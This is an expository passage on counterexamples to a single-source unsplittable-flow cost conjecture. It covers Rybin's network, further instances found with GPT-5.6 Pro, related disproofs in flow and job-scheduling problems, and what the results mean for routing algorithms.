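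They then put arcs back in every way that follows two rules. Each terminal receives at most one new arc, and that arc must start on the terminal's own path from the source, before the last vertex on that path, so it is a shortcut that bypasses the end of the path. A shortcut to t₁ can start at s or u, and a shortcut to t₂ or t₃ can start at s, u or v.

A counterexample needs at least three shortcuts. With one shortcut, only one shipment has a choice of route. Both routes are admissible, because neither raises any load by more than that shipment's size, and the fractional flow is an average of the two. With two shortcuts, if both shipments can take their tree paths, the planner can choose each shipment's route independently. Otherwise the shipments collide, their shares add up to less than one, and the earlier two-terminal argument applies.

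With three shortcuts there are 2 · 3 · 3 = 18 placements. Swapping t₂ and t₃ does not change the tree, so only 12 are distinct. Each placement determines which terminals' choices affect the load on each backbone arc. Two terminals can collide only on an arc that both of their tree paths use and both of their shortcuts avoid.

| Where the shortcuts start | Placements | Can it fail? |
|---|---|---|
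| t₂ or t₃, or both, from v | 6 | no |
| t₂ and t₃ both from s, or both from u | 4 | no |
| t₁ from u, and t₂ and t₃ from s and u | 1 | no |
| t₁ from s, and t₂ and t₃ from s and u | 1 | yes |

If the shortcut to t₂ or t₃ starts at v, it avoids only the arc v→w, which goods for t₁ never use. The terminal with that shortcut therefore cannot collide with t₁, so there are at most two colliding pairs. No backbone arc is affected by all three choices, so three free shipments fit together whenever every two of them do. The random-number argument then rules out a counterexample.

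In the five other placements that cannot fail, t₁ can collide with t₂ or t₃ only on arcs where all three choices matter. Suppose all three pairs do collide. The limit on such an arc includes the whole free amount G, so the two collisions of t₁ require

G < d₁ + d₂ − D and G < d₁ + d₃ − D.

Since D is at least as large as every demand, G must be smaller than each of the three demands. Dividing by the smallest demand shows that the free shares add up to less than one. Every pair collides, but the point α lies inside the tetrahedron. If fewer pairs collide, the arguments for Rybin's graph also apply here.

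The remaining placement, Rybin's, avoids this problem because the shortcut to t₃ starts at u. Only the choices of t₁ and t₂ then matter on s→u, and the free amount for t₃ does not loosen the condition for their collision.

The counterexample fails if u→t₃ is replaced with an arc s→t₃ at the same unit cost and Rybin's other numbers are kept. The fractional flow still costs 58, but the load on s→u falls from 24 to 14 because the 10 units on the paid route to t₃ no longer cross it. The limit on s→u is now 29. The shipments to t₁ and t₂ put only 25 units on that arc when both travel free, and they also fit on the rest of the backbone. The only cost is then 30 for the shipment to t₃, which is less than the fractional cost of 58.

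The uniqueness result covers only this tree and this kind of shortcut. Other trees also lead to counterexamples. Ge and colleagues found this one by taking Rybin's finished network apart, so the result does not show that someone without that network would have chosen it.

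## Later counterexamples, and why none was found earlier

Other counterexamples soon followed the first. Ge and colleagues gave their theory to GPT-5.6 Pro, the model that had found Rybin's network, and asked it for more. It found six new instances on the same graph in about 25 minutes.

### A recipe in whole numbers

The model had to find instances in whole numbers that were not just multiples of Rybin's. From the four inequalities it derived a recipe that Ge and colleagues had not stated. Put the smallest demand at t₂, and let the amounts that the fractional flow sends by the free routes be

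g₁ = d₁ − d₂, g₂ = 2d₂ − D − 1, g₃ = d₃ − d₂.

Any two shipments that both travel free then exceed the limit on one backbone arc by exactly one unit. For t₁ and t₂, for example, g₁ + g₂ + D equals d₁ + d₂ − 1. The remaining step is to find three demands for which the free amounts are positive and the free shares add up to more than one. Rybin's instance has this form, since demands of 15, 10 and 15 give free amounts of 5, 4 and 5.

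Demands of 9, 7 and 9 give free amounts of 2, 4 and 2, so the paid routes carry 7, 3 and 7. The model set the unit costs on the three paid arcs to 7, 9 and 7. Sending any whole shipment by its paid route then costs 63, and the fractional flow costs 7·7 + 9·3 + 7·7 = 125.

| Backbone arc | Fractional load | Limit | Free shipments that overload it | Their load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→u | 15 | 24 | t₁ and t₂ | 25 |
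| u→v | 8 | 17 | t₁ and t₃ | 18 |
| v→w | 6 | 15 | t₂ and t₃ | 16 |

As in Rybin's instance, both routes to t₃ use the arc s→u, so the load on that arc always includes the whole shipment to t₃. At most one shipment can travel free, so every admissible unsplittable flow costs at least 2·63 = 126.

No example on this graph has smaller whole numbers. For given whole-number demands, the weighted sum used earlier to find which demands can work also shows that the recipe gives the largest possible total free share. If both outer demands equal D, this total is

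4 − 2d₂/D − (D + 1)/d₂,

which is never more than 4 − 2√(2(D + 1)/D). That bound exceeds one only when D is greater than 8, and making one outer demand smaller only lowers the total. With D = 9, the only demands that work are 9, 7 and 9.

The model's other five instances use slightly larger numbers:

| Demands | Free amounts | Unit costs of paid arcs | Fractional cost | Cheapest admissible cost |
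|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 7, 5 | 98 | 99 |
| 10, 8, 10 | 2, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 79 | 80 |
| 16, 12, 16 | 4, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 96 |
| 15, 12, 16 | 3, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 93 |
| 17, 12, 18 | 5, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 2 | 69 | 70 |

With demands of 16, 12 and 16, keeping the shipments whole adds 4.3% to the cost, compared with 3.4% in Rybin's instance.

### A network with a different obstruction

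Ge and colleagues needed two attempts to get a counterexample on a new graph. They first asked the model for a "genuinely different topology", and after about 75 minutes it returned a network with four terminals and costs of 125 and 126. But this network became Rybin's graph when one terminal was deleted and the two arcs were merged at a vertex that goods then only passed through. So they opened a new conversation and ruled out any network that could be reduced to Rybin's graph in this way.

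After about 50 minutes, the model returned a network with nine vertices. Its backbone has four arcs, s→u→v→w→x. On each route with a nonzero cost, only the last arc has a cost.

| Terminal | Demand | Paid route | Amount | Unit cost | Free route | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 13 | s→u→t₁ | 10 | 60 | s→u→v→w→t₁ | 3 |
| t₂ | 12 | s→u→t₂ | 1 | 65 | s→u→v→t₂ | 11 |
| t₃ | 10 | s→t₃ | 3 | 78 | s→u→v→w→x→t₃ | 7 |
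| t₄ | 13 | s→u→v→t₄ | 11 | 60 | s→u→v→w→x→t₄ | 2 |

The fractional flow costs 600 + 65 + 234 + 660 = 1,559, and sending any whole shipment by its paid route costs 780. Three arcs restrict which shipments can travel free:

- On u→v, the free shipments to t₁, t₂ and t₃ may total at most 34 units. All three together total 35.
- On v→w, those to t₁, t₃ and t₄ may total at most 25. The shipments to t₁ and t₄ alone total 26.
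- On w→x, those to t₃ and t₄ may total at most 22, and together they total 23.

The planner therefore cannot send three shipments free. The shipments to t₁, t₂ and t₃ together overload u→v, and any other three include the shipment to t₄ along with the one to t₁ or t₃. At least two shipments must incur a cost, so every admissible unsplittable flow costs at least 1,560.

In Rybin's network every pair of terminals collides, and these collisions form a triangle. Here the only collisions are between t₄ and t₁ and between t₄ and t₃. If these were the only restrictions, the planner could draw a random number, as before, and obtain the fractional flow as an average of admissible ones. The additional limit on u→v, which involves three shipments at once, prevents this. Together, the restrictions allow at most two free shipments out of four, but the free shares add up to 1,561/780, just over two. A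 search limited to odd cycles of colliding pairs would miss this network.

The new network does not contain Rybin's graph, because three arcs leave the source in Rybin's graph and only two do in the new network. Deleting parts of a network or merging arcs at a vertex that goods only pass through can't increase the number of arcs leaving the source.

A repeat of the experiment produced a network with five terminals. In suitable units, the fractional flow costs 71 and the cheapest admissible flow costs 72. Again, at most two shipments can travel at zero cost.

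Ge and colleagues also tried the task without their theory, giving the model only the problem statement and Rybin's example. It returned Rybin's network with one small change. The arcs with nonzero cost to t₁ and t₂ now started at a new vertex q, and a single arc ran from the source to q. The demands, the amounts and the costs of 58 and 60 stayed the same. Since only two arcs now left the source, the network technically satisfied the ban on containing Rybin's graph.

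They take this as a sign that, without a theory to organise the search, the model has difficulty moving away from a known example. That may be right, but they describe only one such run in detail, and the model did meet the conditions as written. In July, GPT-5.6 Pro had found the original network without a theory or an example to copy.

### Starting from ten thousand trees

Another experiment tested whether the method depends on a lucky starting tree. The model had to fix an arborescence with three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices, add one shortcut to each terminal, and only then look for demands, flows and costs.

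It listed 10,045 starting classes, each consisting of a tree and the points where its shortcuts begin. Many of them produce the same conflicts, because the conflicts depend only on which terminals' choices affect the load on each arc. Grouping the classes that produce the same conflicts left 572 patterns. The model found working numbers for 326 of the patterns, which cover 2,535 of the starting classes.

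| Terminals | Starting classes | Classes with a counterexample | Tree shapes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 782 | 212 | 24 |
| 5 | 9,219 | 2,317 | 67 |
| Total | 10,045 | 2,535 | 94 |

The run took about 62 minutes. A separate program then used exact arithmetic to check all 77,584 unsplittable flows in the 2,535 networks and found no errors. The six successes with three terminals all share the conflict pattern of Rybin's network, and one of them is his graph.

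In every successful case, the network allows at most r free shipments, while the free shares add up to more than r. The list of starting classes is complete within the stated limits, but the search for numbers was not exhaustive, so some of the other 7,510 classes may also have counterexamples, perhaps with a different kind of obstruction.

### Encoding any pattern of conflicts

In *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, Afrasyab proves more generally that load limits can produce any finite pattern of conflict in which each shipment may travel free by itself. For any list of forbidden combinations of two or more shipments, there is a network without directed cycles in which a set of shipments can travel free exactly when it contains none of those combinations.

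All demands in the construction are 1. Each main terminal has a direct arc with positive cost and a chain of zero-cost arcs. The chain contains one test arc for every forbidden combination that includes the terminal. Each forbidden combination also has an auxiliary terminal, whose shipment must cross one of that combination's test arcs.

If all the shipments in a forbidden combination travel free, each of the combination's test arcs already carries one unit, so the auxiliary shipment has to raise the load on one of them to 2. If any of the shipments takes its direct arc instead, that shipment's test arc is empty, and the auxiliary shipment can use it.

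The fractional flow sends a quarter of each main shipment along its chain and divides each auxiliary shipment evenly among its test arcs. A test arc for a combination of m shipments therefore has load 1/4 + 1/m. Adding the allowance of 1 gives a limit of at most 1.75, so the arc can carry only one shipment.

Hybrid paths exist in this network but do not undermine the counterexample. An auxiliary shipment may follow the beginning of a chain first, but it must still use one of its test arcs, because every arc into its terminal starts where one of those arcs ends. A main shipment can also join its chain partway, but only over an arc with a positive cost.

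The theorem does not by itself produce counterexamples to the cost conjecture. For instance, if each of three terminals collides with the other two, free shares of 1/4 each add up to 3/4, less than one, so the fractional flow is still an average of permitted choices. Afrasyab therefore changed the numbers for one family of patterns, in which 2k + 1 terminals are arranged in a ring and each collides with its two neighbours, so at most k of them can travel free.

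With five terminals in the ring, each main demand is 17/20 and each free share is 41/102. The shares add up to 2 + 1/102, but only two shipments can travel free. The network has 31 vertices and 45 arcs, and a program checked all 59,049 of its unsplittable flows. If the allowance is 7/12 of D, the cheapest unsplittable flow within the limits costs 906/102, while the fractional flow costs 905/102.

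But the cost conjecture allows an increase of D, so the example no longer works. Sending an auxiliary shipment normally incurs a cost when it joins a chain partway along. If it follows the chain from the source instead, it travels free but puts one unit on a connecting arc with a fractional load of 41/120. This requires an allowance of at least 79/120 of D, or about 0.66D. The planner can then send all the auxiliary shipments free and pay only for the five main ones, for a total cost of 5, compared with about 8.9 for the fractional flow.

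Larger rings do worse. The allowance at which the examples stop working is always below

(k + 2)/(2(k + 1)) · D,

which is 3D/4 for three terminals, 2D/3 for five, and approaches D/2 as the ring grows. Rybin's instance, by contrast, remains a counterexample until the allowance reaches 16/15 of D, and the one with demands 9, 7 and 9 until it reaches 10/9 of D. Afrasyab acknowledges that the family is not a stronger refutation and that the idea of encoding conflicts this way may already be folklore. Its value is that it shows how much variety load limits allow, even though this particular family doesn't reach D.

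### A counterexample that needs no costs

*Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* disproves Morell and Skutella's two-sided conjecture, which has no cost condition and requires only an unsplittable flow whose loads are all within D of the fractional ones. AI systems found the counterexamples, and the human authors simplified and checked them. The authors used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5.

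The smallest version of the simpler construction has 17 shipments, the largest of size 32. Five shipments of that size must each take one of eight routes, a left and a right route through each of four identical gadgets. Suppose that some unsplittable flow keeps every load within 32 of its fractional value. Then no two of the five shipments can share a route, because together they would put 64 units on an arc with a fractional load of 20. With five shipments and only four gadgets, some gadget must have one of them on its left route and another on its right route.

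That gadget also contains three terminals of its own, with demands 32, 22 and 32 from left to right. Each of their shipments can go by the left or the right. The gadget is symmetric, so we can assume that the shipment of 22 goes left. The other two then have no good choice:

1. If the shipment to the right-hand terminal also goes left, an arc with a fractional load of 53 carries 32 + 32 + 22 = 86 units, an increase of 33. It must therefore go right.
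2. If the shipment to the left-hand terminal goes left, an arc on the right with a fractional load of 33 is left empty, a decrease of 33. It must therefore go right too.
3. An arc on the right with a fractional load of 63 now carries three shipments of 32, or 96 units, which is again an increase of 33.

Some load must therefore change by at least 33, although D is only 32. In larger versions of the network, the unavoidable change approaches 9/8 of D. The second step uses the lower limit on loads, so this argument does not conflict with the 1999 theorem, which limits only increases.

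A separate construction disproves the conjecture even in a special case about scheduling, where jobs arrive in a fixed order and each machine's running total of work must stay close to its fractional value. With 13 machines and 24 jobs, the longest of length 43, some running total is off by at least 44 however the jobs are assigned.

### How rare are working numbers?

Rybin's network is smaller than any of the later counterexamples on other graphs, which makes it more puzzling that nobody found it for 26 years. As an explanation, Ge and colleagues first cite the number of possible graphs. Seven labelled vertices allow 42 possible arcs, which gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, graphs.

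This figure overstates the difficulty, because a search can ignore graphs with directed cycles. That leaves 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) graphs for a fixed order of the vertices, and many of these differ only in how their vertices are named. The list is too long to search by hand but short enough for a computer.

Ge and colleagues estimate that even on the right graph, only one choice of numbers in 1.2 million gives a counterexample. They scale the largest demand to 1 and treat every combination of the remaining choices as equally likely. Those choices are the other two demands, which terminal receives each demand, how each shipment is split between its two routes, and how a fixed total cost is divided among the three routes that have costs.

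Most of this rarity comes from the costs, which a sensible search would not choose at random. A linear program can find costs that work, and on this graph it is enough to make the three paid routes equally expensive. If we count every case in which some costs work, the proportion rises to about one in 2,500. With demands fixed at 15, 10 and 15, one in 108 of the possible splits works, so a program that drew splits at random would need 108 attempts on average.

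The proportion of counterexamples also depends on what counts as a random choice. If a program tries only whole-number demands up to 9 and splits them into whole units, there are 157,464 cases, and only one, with demands 9, 7 and 9, is a counterexample. That is much rarer than one in 2,500, yet an ordinary computer could check every case quickly. Rarity makes a search hard only if each case takes a long time to check or there are too many cases to get through.

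Each attempt by hand takes a lot of work, and the simplest numbers all fail. Demands of 3, 2 and 3 have the same ratio as Rybin's, but no counterexample with these demands splits them into whole units, halves or thirds, and quarters are the coarsest units that work. A mathematician who had drawn the right graph and tried a few easy numbers would have found a low-cost admissible routing every time and had good reason to try something else.

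The same figures help explain why GPT-5.6 Pro's early tests found no counterexample. The model reported 7,626 tests in its first round. At one success in 2,500, that many random tests on Rybin's graph would produce about three counterexamples, but the model spread its tests over many graphs. Most of the tests were on layered networks, where every route to a given terminal has the same number of arcs. Rybin's graph was not among these networks, because its routes to t₁ have either one arc or three.

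### Could a person have found it?

Ge and colleagues suggest that a human researcher who had their method before the disproof could plausibly have found a counterexample relatively quickly. The method is to start from a small tree, add shortcuts, work out which free shipments conflict, and look for a fractional flow that is not an average of the permitted choices.

Their tree experiment supports this to some extent. Six of the 44 starting classes with three terminals lead to a counterexample, so someone trying them in random order would find one that does after six or seven tries on average. The mathematical tools were also old. Martens, Salazar and Skutella published the convex-combination form of the conjecture in 2007, and the theorem about stable sets that Ge and colleagues use dates from 1975.

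But all of these experiments started from Rybin's counterexample. The method came from analysing his network, and even the model that worked without the theory was given his example. No one has tested the method with a person or a model that did not already know the conjecture was false. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that, while the question was open, failure on a few trees could easily have led researchers to give up on the approach. With three terminals, 38 of the 44 classes gave no counterexample, so a run of early failures was likely.

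Such failures would also have seemed to confirm that the conjecture was true. Most specialists appear to have believed it was, since their published work on it consists almost entirely of partial proofs. Scientific American reports that experts had similarly put more effort into proving the unit distance conjecture than disproving it, and that the few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to pursue a long and tedious approach without some hint of success.

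Rybin's counterexample needed only a small graph and an unusual choice of numbers, unlike the unit distance counterexample, which needed a difficult construction in high dimensions. The most likely reason nobody found a counterexample for 26 years is therefore that nobody ran a broad computer search for small ones.

Specialists had not necessarily neglected the problem. On the discussion site Tildes, skybrian's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* quotes a post in which Rybin said he thought almost all experts on flows in graphs had considered it. This is only his impression, and it is hard to check because people seldom publish failed attempts.

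An essay that skybrian quotes in the same discussion gives an example from algebraic geometry. An AI model answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck with a short counterexample. A mathematician at Imperial College London said the counterexample was so easy that people could not have spent enough time on the question. The essay's author had once worked hard on the question for a week, but did not tell this colleague.

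## What the disproof changes for routing theory

The cost conjecture fails even for planar networks without directed cycles, because Rybin's network is one, as Afrasyab notes in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*. Every stronger conjecture also fails, including Morell and Skutella's two-sided conjecture with costs. The 1999 theorem still holds because it does not involve cost.

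The two-sided conjecture without costs could still have been true after July, but *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* disproved it in August. Each row of the following table is a claim that every fractional flow has a corresponding unsplittable flow with a certain property. The columns give the claim's status in all acyclic networks and in planar acyclic networks.

| Property | All | Planar |
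|---|---|---|
| No load rises by more than D | proved | proved |
| No load falls by more than D | proved | proved |
| No load rises or falls by more than D | disproved | proved |
| No load rises by more than D, at no extra cost | disproved | disproved |
| No load rises or falls by more than 2D | open | proved |
| No load rises or falls by more than 2D, at no extra cost | open | proved |

Traub and colleagues proved the two-sided bound of D for planar networks, so the August counterexample cannot be planar.

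All six properties hold when the demands are equal, when the larger of any two demands is a multiple of the smaller, and when the network is series-parallel. In these cases, existing proofs show that a routing can keep every load within D of its fractional value at no extra cost.

The main open question is whether any fixed multiple of D is enough to preserve cost in every network. The reduction by Swamy and colleagues could still help answer it, because it works for any error bound. If some unsplittable flow always keeps its loads within CD of the fractional ones, above or below, for a constant C, then some unsplittable flow keeps them within 2CD at no extra cost. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* lists the case C = 2 as an open problem. Proving it would give a cost-preserving bound of 4D. If no multiple of D preserves cost, then no multiple works for the two-sided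 bound either.

Skutella's bound for arbitrary demands restricts which networks could be stronger counterexamples. It guarantees an unsplittable flow that costs no more than the fractional flow and has loads below 2x(a) + D, so the load on each arc rises by less than x(a) + D. A counterexample to the conjecture with 5D in place of D, for example, must have an arc with a fractional load above 4D. The largest load in Rybin's network is 24, or 1.6D.

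### How much allowance the counterexamples need

Rybin's instance stops being a counterexample once the allowance reaches 16 units (16/15 of D), because each pair of free shipments raises the load on one backbone arc by 16 units (from 24 to 40, from 14 to 30, or from 9 to 25).

Other numbers on the same graph need a larger allowance. Take the symmetric family, with demands 1, β and 1, free shares r, q and r, and equal costs for sending a whole shipment by any of the three paid routes. Here D = 1. If t₂ and one of the other terminals both receive their shipments free, the load on the arc where they collide rises by

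1 + β − r − βq.

If t₁ and t₃ both do, the load on u→v rises by

2 − 2r − βq.

The instance remains a counterexample for any allowance below both numbers, provided that the free shares add up to more than one, so that 2r + q > 1. Lowering q makes both numbers larger, so q should be only just above 1 − 2r. Setting q = 1 − 2r gives the limits

1 + (2β − 1)r and 2 − β − 2(1 − β)r.

For β between 1/2 and 1, the limit for pairs that include t₂ rises with r, and the limit for t₁ and t₃ falls. The best r makes them equal. This happens at r = 1 − β, where both limits are

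1 + (1 − β)(2β − 1).

The product is zero at β = 1/2 and β = 1, and largest halfway between, at β = 3/4, where the limit is 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 9/8. Instances can come as close to 9/8 as we like, but none reaches it, because the cost gap disappears when the free shares add up to one.

For example, let the demands be 80, 60 and 80, the free amounts 20, 31 and 20, and the unit costs on the paid arcs 3, 4 and 3. The fractional flow costs 3·60 + 4·29 + 3·60 = 476. Sending any whole shipment by its paid route costs 240, and sending any two by their free routes raises the load on some arc by 89. If the allowance is below 89, at most one shipment can go free, so the planner must pay for at least two, at a cost of at least 480. The threshold of 89 is 89/80 of D, or about 1.11D.

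No other choice of demands, fractional flow or costs on this graph can push the limit past 9/8. The proof by Ge and colleagues that all three pairs must collide still works if the allowance is λD with λ ≥ 1. We can then repeat the calculation that determined which demands work, where ρ and σ are the smallest and middle demands divided by D. The larger allowance lowers the right side of each of the three collision inequalities by λ − 1. The multipliers in that calculation add up to 1/ρ, so the bound on the total free share becomes

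4 − ρ − 1/ρ − ρ/σ − (λ − 1)/ρ.

This exceeds one only if λ < 3ρ − ρ² − ρ²/σ. The right side is largest when σ = 1, where it equals 1 + (1 − ρ)(2ρ − 1), the formula for the symmetric family.

The same family shows how much extra cost a planner may have to accept for a given allowance λD. With r = 1 − β, all three pairs collide when βq < 2β − λ. The total free share can then come arbitrarily close to 4 − 2β − λ/β, which is largest at β = √(λ/2). The cheapest flow within the allowance costs up to

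2/(2√(2λ) − 1)

times as much as the fractional flow.

| Allowance | Extra cost this family can force (limit) |
|---|---|
| D | 9.4% |
| 1.05D | 5.4% |
| 1.1D | 1.7% |
| 1.125D | none |

No published network seems to require an allowance larger than 9/8 of D. The nine-vertex network that GPT-5.6 Pro found for Ge and colleagues needs 14/13 of D, and Afrasyab's odd-cycle family stays below D. The August counterexample to the two-sided conjecture also approaches 9/8, but by a different argument and without costs.

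The smallest multiple of D that always preserves cost therefore lies between 9/8 and 2 for planar networks. The same lower bound holds for general networks, but nobody has proved a constant upper bound. With k terminals, an allowance of kD is always enough, because the planner can send every shipment along the cheapest of its planned paths, but that bound is of little use when there are thousands of terminals.

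### What an algorithm can still guarantee

An algorithm that looks for a low-cost whole routing within given capacities can start by solving the linear program for fractional flows. The optimal cost of that program is a lower bound on the cost of every whole routing that fits the capacities. If the cost conjecture had been true and had come with an efficient algorithm, that algorithm could have found a whole routing that costs no more than this bound and exceeds each capacity by at most D.

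Rybin's network makes that guarantee impossible. If each capacity equals the fractional load, the linear program's only solution costs 58, while every whole routing that exceeds the capacities by at most 15 costs at least 60. An algorithm whose guarantee is measured against the linear program must therefore allow more extra load, more cost, or both.

A weaker guarantee is still possible, in which the routing exceeds the capacities by at most D and costs no more than the cheapest whole routing that respects them. Rybin's network does not test this guarantee, because no whole routing fits within its capacities. For instance, the shipment to t₁ has size 15, but the two arcs into t₁ have capacities of 10 and 5. Whenever some whole routing does fit, the cheapest one meets the guarantee, so the only question is whether an algorithm can quickly find a routing that meets it. A proof would need a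 better lower bound on the cost than the linear program provides.

The disproof also leaves open how well an algorithm can limit congestion within a budget when no demand exceeds the smallest capacity. A proof of the cost conjecture could have improved Skutella's factor of 3 to 2. Rybin's instance disproves the conjecture but does not rule out a factor of 2.

If every capacity in the network is at least 15 and large enough for the fractional flow, the backbone arcs have capacities of at least 24, 15 and 15, and doubling them gives at least 48, 30 and 30. Sending the shipments to t₁ and t₃ at no cost puts loads of 30, 30 and 15 on these arcs, which fits within the doubled capacities, and the whole routing costs only 30. The collisions in Rybin's instance depend on arcs whose capacities are smaller than the largest shipment, and the factor of 2 was only meant for networks without such arcs.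 No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3/2 unless P = NP, so the best possible factor could still be anywhere from 3/2 to 3.

The disproof does not affect Skutella's algorithm, its bound of 2x(a) + D or its delivery in eight rounds. The factor of 2 for congestion and the five rounds that Dinitz, Garg and Goemans obtained without costs also still hold.

### Why practical routing changes little

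Rybin claims that the result matters for logistics and internet traffic. This is true for people who design algorithms for these fields, because they can stop looking for one with the conjectured guarantee. But no such algorithm existed for general networks, so no company's routing software could have relied on one. Traub and colleagues note that researchers have implemented and tested several algorithms whose load limits are multiples of the fractional load. The disproof does not change how well those algorithms work.

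The guarantee also concerned the worst case. Rybin's instance has only three shipments and is finely balanced. Any two free shipments overload a shared road by one unit, and the three paid routes all cost the same for a whole shipment. Even so, keeping the shipments whole adds only 3.4% to the cost. A planner with so few shipments can compare all the routings. For larger problems, integer programming software can look for the cheapest routing without any theorem about how far it may be from the fractional routing.

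The exact multiple of D matters less when a road carries many small shipments. If the largest shipment, D, is 10 pallets and a road carries 1,000, an allowance of D is 1% of the road's load and an allowance of 2D is 2%. Most planners would hardly notice the difference. However, nobody has proved that 2D is enough in a general network.

The conjecture also holds for the shipment sizes used in some industries. If every shipment is a single 20-foot or 40-foot container and its demand is its length, the larger demand is twice the smaller, so Skutella's theorem for demands that divide one another applies. The theorem would no longer apply if 30-foot shipments were added, but that alone would not create a counterexample.

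### Assigning jobs that arrive in order

Both disproofs also affect a family of problems in which a planner assigns jobs to machines one after another. Each machine's running total is the combined length of the jobs it has received so far. A fractional assignment divides each job among the machines, and the planner wants to assign whole jobs while keeping every running total close to its fractional value at all times. Through the translation into networks described earlier, the two-sided conjecture would have implied that some assignment of whole jobs always keeps the difference between each running total and its fractional value to at most the length of the longest job.

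Liu and Reis proved this in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling* (2025) for the case where any machine can do any job. They started from the chairman assignment problem, which dates from the 1970s. A union of states chooses one member each year to provide the chairman. Each state is entitled to a fraction of each year's chairmanship, and the number of chairmen it has provided should never be far from its accumulated entitlement. Tijdeman proved in 1973 that the gap never has to exceed one chairmanship. That same year, Meijer found the exact limit for m states, 1 − 1/(2m − 2).

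Liu and Reis extended this limit to jobs of different lengths, where it becomes (1 − 1/(2m − 2))D for m machines and a longest job of length D. A simpler version of their algorithm gives the bound D. For each new job, it applies two rules:

1. A machine is a candidate if its fractional total, including its share of the new job, is at least the total length of the jobs it has already received.
2. Among the candidates, the job goes to the machine that would be the earliest to fall D behind if it received nothing more.

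A candidate is not yet ahead, so one more job can put it at most D ahead. The proof that no machine falls more than D behind is by contradiction. Suppose one does, and call a machine urgent if its deadline under the second rule has passed by then. When the last job to go to a non-urgent machine was assigned, no urgent machine was a candidate, so all the urgent machines were ahead of their fractional totals. Every later job went to an urgent machine. But by the end no urgent machine is ahead, and one is more than D behind. Their combined fractional totals must therefore have grown by more than the combined length of the later jobs, which is impossible.

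This theorem still holds. The harder version, in which a job may go only to machines that have a positive fractional share of it, is called weighted carpooling. The earliest-deadline rule fails there because the machine it chooses may not be allowed to do the job. Liu and Reis stated the conjecture that an error of D is still enough, and they and two coauthors disproved it in August.

The smallest instance in the construction has 13 machines and 24 jobs. One machine is shared, and the other twelve form four groups of three. The jobs arrive in four blocks of six, one for each group. In each block, two jobs of length 43 can go either to the shared machine or to a machine in the group, and the fractional assignment gives the shared machine 27 hours of each, or 54 in total. If the shared machine receives both jobs in any block, some machine in that group must at some point be at least 44 hours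 away from its fractional total. If it receives at most one in every block, it falls at least 11 hours behind its fractional total each time, and at least 44 hours behind after all four. Either way, the error exceeds the length of the longest job, which is 43 hours. In larger versions of the instance, the unavoidable error approaches 11/10 of D.

Liu and Reis had also conjectured that an error of D is enough when any machine can do any job but a job's length depends on the machine. Here D is the largest of these lengths. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* reports that Angus Muffatti refuted this conjecture with the help of AI. His refutation also disproves a broader conjecture by Liu and Reis that combined several such statements. Neither counterexample directly settles their conjecture about committees, in which several states are chosen each year and every state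 can serve.

### Consequences for scheduling

The carpooling conjecture mattered because an efficient algorithm for it would have given the factor of 3 mentioned earlier for minimising the longest time from any job's arrival to its completion. If every running total stays within CD of its fractional value, the same argument gives a factor of 2C + 1. Because C must now be at least 11/10, this argument cannot give a factor below 3.2.

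Some larger constant C may still work for every instance. Bansal, Rohwedder and Svensson conjectured that one does, even when a job's length depends on the machine. The best proved bound still grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of jobs, as does the factor of the best scheduling algorithm that *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* reports.

One special case already has a constant-factor approximation. Liu and Reis considered machines that close at different times, where a job can go to any machine that is still open when the job arrives. They run their algorithm on the jobs in reverse order, so a machine that closes early becomes one that joins late. Such a machine has no fractional share of the jobs that come before it joins, so the algorithm never assigns it any of those jobs. For m machines, the resulting schedule is within a factor of 3 − 1/(m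 − 1) of the best. Assigning each job on arrival to the available machine with the least work left can produce a schedule that is worse than the best by a factor that grows with the logarithm of m.

*Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* applies the reduction by Swamy and colleagues beyond network flows, to a more general selection problem. A structure called a matroid determines which sets of items are allowed, and the running total of the chosen items' weights, taken in a fixed order, must stay close to its fractional value. Given any error bound for this problem, the reduction guarantees a selection that costs no more than the fractional solution and has at most twice that error. The paper conjectures that the error can always be kept within a constant multiple of the largest weight, and proves a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. When the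 only constraint is how many items to choose, it proves that the error never has to exceed the largest weight.

Another linked conjecture turned out to be true. In online carpooling, two people share a car on each trip, and an algorithm must choose the driver before knowing who will travel next, while trying to keep everyone's driving duties balanced. Kulkarni, Reis and Rothvoss conjectured that if the sequence of T trips is fixed in advance, a randomized algorithm can, with high probability, keep the largest imbalance within a constant multiple of the cube root of log T. *Online carpooling against an oblivious adversary* proved this in November 2026. The result matches a lower bound from the 1990s, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.
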